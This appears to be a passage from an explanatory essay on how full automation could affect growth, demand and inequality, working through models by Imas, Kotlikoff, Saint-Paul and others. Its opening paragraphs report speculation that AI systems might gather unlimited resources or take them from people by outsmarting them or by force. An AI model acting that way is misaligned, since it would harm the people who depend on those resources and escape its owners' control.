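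Korinek writes that machines might accumulate wealth legally by being more productive or more patient than people, or might take resources by outsmarting people or by force. Computer viruses already use other people's computers without permission. He also cites Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's claim that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to gather unlimited resources, because they are useful for almost any goal. The claim is weaker for a system that has a small task to finish or that its owners can switch off. But if many independent AI systems had different goals, the selection argument would apply to them too, and those that reinvested the most would come to control the most resources.

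No AI system today owns property in its own right. Korinek's closest present-day examples are technology companies, which spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, but their shareholders are ultimately people or institutions run by people. In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) describes a path on which AI develops from a tool into an adviser, then an agent and finally an autonomous actor. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think AI agents that can do long, complex tasks with little human oversight may be working throughout the economy within a decade. Such agents could buy a great deal for their owners even if they had no wants of their own.

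How much of the machines' spending counts as output depends on accounting rules. Suppose an economy run entirely by machines produces $60 worth of electricity in a year, which the machines use up, and $100 worth of new chips. Under present rules, the electricity is a cost of making the chips, so GDP is $100. If statisticians treated the machines as consumers, the electricity would count as consumption and GDP would be $160. If electricity and chip production grew equally fast, GDP would grow at the same rate under both rules.

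Such an economy might not benefit people. Korinek warns that if machines competed with people for land and energy, most people might be unable to afford what they need to live. When people own the machines and choose to let them multiply, the growth at least serves a human desire for wealth, health or security. If the machines kept everything they made, GDP could still grow by 30% a year without serving any human demand.

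## Who has the income to buy

The households Vollrath describes stop buying because they have enough. In a demand shortfall, many people still want more, but people and companies together spend too little, so the economy produces less than it could. Both can happen at once if automation moves income from workers who want more to owners who have enough.

Total income equals total output, so people as a whole always earn enough to buy everything the economy sells. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Kotlikoff recalls the related principle that supply creates its own demand, known as Say's law. If wages disappear, the owners of the machines receive the money instead, so the popular worry that nobody could afford what the robots make cannot be literally right. Demand falls short only if the owners neither consume this income nor invest it in new machines.

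*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* uses the example of an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and output rises. When machines pick the coconuts too, the workers have no other work and earn nothing. The owners together still want only 200 units a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 sit idle. If the owners wanted more, or if the workers had an income, somebody would buy the rest.

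### Moving income from spenders to savers

Imas turns the parable into a model in which people differ in their marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra unit of income that a person spends on consumption. Output, Y, is whatever people buy:

Y = B + mY, so Y = B/(1 − m)

B is baseline consumption, which does not depend on income, and m is the average propensity to consume, weighted by each group's share of income. When m is higher, sellers spend more of what they receive, so each purchase leads to more purchases.

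Before automation, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra income, while owners receive the other 40% and spend 20% of any extra. The average share of extra income spent is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With baseline consumption of 38, output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation then cuts labour's share of income to 5%, and the average share of extra income spent falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.235. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have nearly enough of the basics, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235), or about 52.

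The result is sensitive to how much more people buy when goods become cheaper. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Baseline consumption after automation | Output if labour's share is 5% | Labour share below which output falls |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 57% |
| 50 | 65 | 43% |
| 60 | 78 | 29% |
| 80 | 105 | none |

With Imas's own baseline of 40, output would shrink if labour's share fell from 60% to just under 57%. This suggests that the model makes it too easy for output to shrink. Imas's argument that labour's share would have to fall a long way first is true only in the lower rows of the table.

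The owners in this example still spend a fifth of any extra income, so they are not satiated. Real owners may spend much less of what they gain from AI. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a figure of 1.6 cents of consumption for each additional dollar of AI profits reflected in the value of people's assets, but this is an input for testing its model, not an estimate.

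### Savings that nobody invests

At the old output of 100, people in Imas's example would now consume only 63.5 and try to save the other 36.5. The model assumes that nobody invests these savings, so goods worth 36.5 go unsold. Companies cut production, incomes fall, and people save less. This continues until output reaches 52, where total saving is zero. In the AK model, the 36.5 would have been invested in new machines and the economy would have grown faster.

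When people want to save more, interest rates normally fall, borrowing becomes cheaper, and companies invest more. Imas therefore adds investment to a second version of the model. Before automation, investment is 15 of the 100 units of output, which leaves 23 for baseline consumption. After labour's share falls to 5%, investment would have to exceed 50 to keep output at 100. If companies keep investing only 15% of output and baseline consumption doesn't change, output falls to 23/(1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37.

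This requires a floor on interest rates. Central banks cannot push rates far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash. If investment would reach 50 only at a rate below that floor, output falls instead.

Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic unless many more projects become profitable. Full automation might make them profitable. In the AK model, households save about half of output when machines earn 50% a year and θ is 2. But machines earn that return only if somebody eventually buys what they make, or if some owners reinvest everything for their own purposes.

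Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, build a fuller model of such a slump. In it, workers spend all their wages, and owners value wealth for its own sake. When companies automate more tasks, income moves from workers to owners and consumption falls. Companies foresee weak sales and invest less, so output drops even as productivity rises. Owners' desire for wealth can therefore lead to growth or a slump, depending on whether their savings pay for new machines.

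In their model, a central bank that keeps everybody employed can turn the slump into a boom. Investment rises first. Workers' consumption follows, because output grows by enough to outweigh the fall in their share of it. The bank may have to accept higher inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates further, so Fornaro and Wolf also recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. They are not predicting a slump. Their results apply mainly to the transition, because the slump depends on wages adjusting slowly, and there would be no wages to adjust or jobs to subsidise once machines did every task.

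Companies might keep replacing workers with AI even if they see that layoffs reduce demand for their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of competing firms to show why. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI can do the job for 30, which saves the firm 70. The laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere, leaving a loss of 70. If half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, the industry loses 35 in sales. In an industry of ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only 3.5 of this loss.

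Each further task is harder to automate. Acting together, the firms would stop once the extra cost of fitting AI to the next task reached 35, but each firm acting alone continues until that cost reaches 66.5. They automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their own profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would change this incentive, but a universal basic income would not. In their basic model, though, firms make the same quantity of goods whether people or machines do the work, so weak demand lowers prices and profits but doesn't reduce output.

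Imas thinks advanced AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. He expects labour's share to fall gradually and less far than in his example, and governments to respond before output shrinks. He also expects new products, such as AI companions and treatments that extend life. These would weaken his result by giving rich owners something to buy and companies a reason to invest. He still thinks weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts.

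### When people save too little

If savings do become investment, moving income to owners can eventually raise output instead. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks offset it. Workers save less than owners, so the economy with the higher labour share builds fewer machines and eventually produces less.

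Output can even fall because people save too little. In the model in *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, people work when young and live on their savings when old. The young either write computer code or provide personal services that machines cannot. Code and physical capital are used to make everything else.

Suppose a new technology makes code last longer. Coders earn more at first, so they save more and the economy builds more capital. But as old code accumulates, companies need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff describes this as living coders competing with dead ones. Some coders move into services, wages fall in both coding and services, and the next generation has less to save. If the stock of capital shrinks enough, output falls even though the technology has improved.

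Imas reports one simulation with a saving rate of 20%. National income rises by 7.8% at first and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. With a saving rate of 85%, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

In *Robots Are Us*, sellers have enough customers, but young people have too little money to invest in capital. Kotlikoff nevertheless describes the outcome as demand limiting supply. The result depends on owners spending everything before they die, whereas Imas's first model depends on owners spending too little. Carroll's evidence that the richest Americans keep most of their wealth in old age counts against the assumption in *Robots Are Us*. Kotlikoff replies that there is hardly any evidence that people widely care about the next generation, but rich people may keep their wealth for other reasons.

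Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, long enough for governments to respond. In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in a related model that redistributing income between generations can ensure that every generation gains. They also find that small improvements in robots can leave later generations worse off even where large ones would make them better off.

### Higher productivity and lower wages

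Workers can lose income to owners even while they keep their jobs. *Distribution and Growth in an Economy with Limited Needs* (Saint-Paul, 2006) models an economy in which people can get only so much benefit from any one good and a monopoly sells each good. As people near that limit, they buy little more when the price falls, so the monopoly has less reason to keep its price low.

A monopoly facing a price elasticity of ε makes the most profit by charging ε/(ε − 1) times its cost. Suppose the marginal utility of each good falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 10 units, when people have enough. The elasticity at c units is then (10 − c)/c. The table shows what happens as workers become more productive, if the number of workers and the number of different goods stay fixed and all customers are alike.

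| Output per worker, and units of each good per person | Price elasticity | Price divided by cost | Real wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.71 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.82 | 18% |

In Saint-Paul's model, wages rise with productivity until people have about three units of each good, less than a third of what they want. After that, the markup of prices over costs grows faster than productivity, and wages fall. Saint-Paul calls these two phases the "Solovian" and "Marxian" zones. Output keeps growing in both, so the economy has no demand shortfall.

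The second phase occurs only if workers can't easily move into inventing new goods. If they could, people would spread their spending over more goods and have less of each, so elasticities would stay high. An earlier version, Saint-Paul (2001), finds that unions that can set wages would also prevent the second phase, but each rise in productivity would then leave fewer people employed making goods.

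Competition would also help workers. If imitators could make each good for 1.5 times the monopoly's cost, no monopoly could charge more than that, and the real wage in the last row would be 3.0 instead of 0.82. Under full automation, nobody would earn a wage for making goods, and high markups would only move income from the owners of machines to the owners of patents.

### What the richest 1% buy

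The distribution of income may also affect what companies invent. Carvalho, Jaimovich and Rebelo (2026), in *The Innovation Engel Curve*, matched the spending of 604,499 American households between 2015 and 2019 to the patents of the companies they bought from. Households in the top 1% by income bought more from companies with few or no patents, and their purchases were 22% to 35% less innovation-intensive than those of other households, depending on the measure of patents.

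Much of the difference comes from luxury companies, defined as those that make more than half of their sales to the 1% of households that spend the most. These households spend 30% of their budgets at luxury companies, while other households spend less than 1%. Luxury companies have an average of 5.8 patents, compared with 12.8 for other companies.

These measures use a company's patents without dividing by its sales, so a large retailer can score higher than a small workshop even if it invents less per dollar of sales. Patents also miss many improvements in services. In the data, rich households buy from companies with fewer patents, but these two problems make that weaker evidence that their money pays for less invention.

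In the model that Carvalho and colleagues build on these data, people can get enough of any mass-market good, but they always want more exclusive goods, which artisans make by hand. When income shifts to the rich, more of it is spent on artisans' goods, and inventing new mass-market goods becomes less profitable. American growth per person slowed from 2.13% a year in the 1980s to 1.65% in the 2010s. In the model, rising inequality accounts for 40% of that slowdown, or about 0.2 percentage points.

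This share depends on the assumption that invention adds new mass-market goods but no new exclusive ones. Carvalho and colleagues ask who would buy mass-produced goods if a few households received most of the gains from automation. If machines could also make exclusive goods, those households might pay for a lot of invention themselves.

### Unmet demand among the world's poor

Most people are far from satiation. Davidson pointed out to Vollrath that average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so output could rise sixfold before everyone lived as Americans do now. If everyone caught up with today's very rich, output would rise 60- to 6,000-fold.

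| World average income rises to | Rise in world output | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| the US average | 6-fold | 7 |
| 10 times the US average | 60-fold | 16 |
| 1,000 times the US average | 6,000-fold | 33 |

Vollrath accepted the first comparison. He agreed that limited demand might have little effect while billions of people were still acquiring the goods that rich countries take for granted, and that significant effects were perhaps 100 years away. But he noted that with growth of 30% a year, everyone would soon be rich enough for those effects to matter.

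He rejected the comparison with the very rich because they favour goods that take more inputs to make, such as hand-spun suits. In his example, 99 ordinary people each consume one unit of goods that takes one unit of inputs to make. A billionaire consumes 10,000 units of goods, each of which takes two units of inputs. If all 100 people consumed as much as the billionaire, productivity would fall slightly, from 0.502 to 0.5 units of output per unit of input.

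Output in this example would still rise 99-fold, from 10,099 units to a million. So Vollrath's answer is about productivity, but his original claim was that output would not grow explosively. A fully automated economy could supply the extra inputs by building more machines, unless buyers insisted on hand-spun yarn.

A more serious problem for Davidson's argument is that poor people's wants create demand only if they have income. In *Secular Satiation*, Saint-Paul finds that when people differ in patience, the patient can end up with all they want while the impatient have almost no wealth or consumption.

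Suppose everyone would have enough at 10 times the US average income, or 60 times the world average, and leave investment aside. World output could rise 60-fold if everybody had the income to reach that level, but only sixfold if just the richest 10% of people had any income. If only 1% did, they would want no more than 60% of what the world produces today, and output would fall, as it does on the island. Redistributing income from that 1% to everyone would raise the limit on output a hundredfold and allow almost 18 more years of growth at 30% a year.

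Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay dividends to all citizens. Citizens could not sell their stakes. Alaska already has a fund that pays residents a dividend. In his first model, dividends that brought workers' share of income back to 60% would raise output from 52 to about 105, if workers spent them as readily as wages. A fund could pay such dividends without spending its capital. If machines earned 50% a year, it could pay out two fifths of its earnings and still grow by 30%.

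But a national fund would do little for people in other countries. If Americans owned all the machines and shared the income equally among themselves, about 4% of the world's people would have money to spend. At the same level of satiation, they would want only 2.4 times what the world produces today, and output growing 30% a year would reach that in a little over three years.
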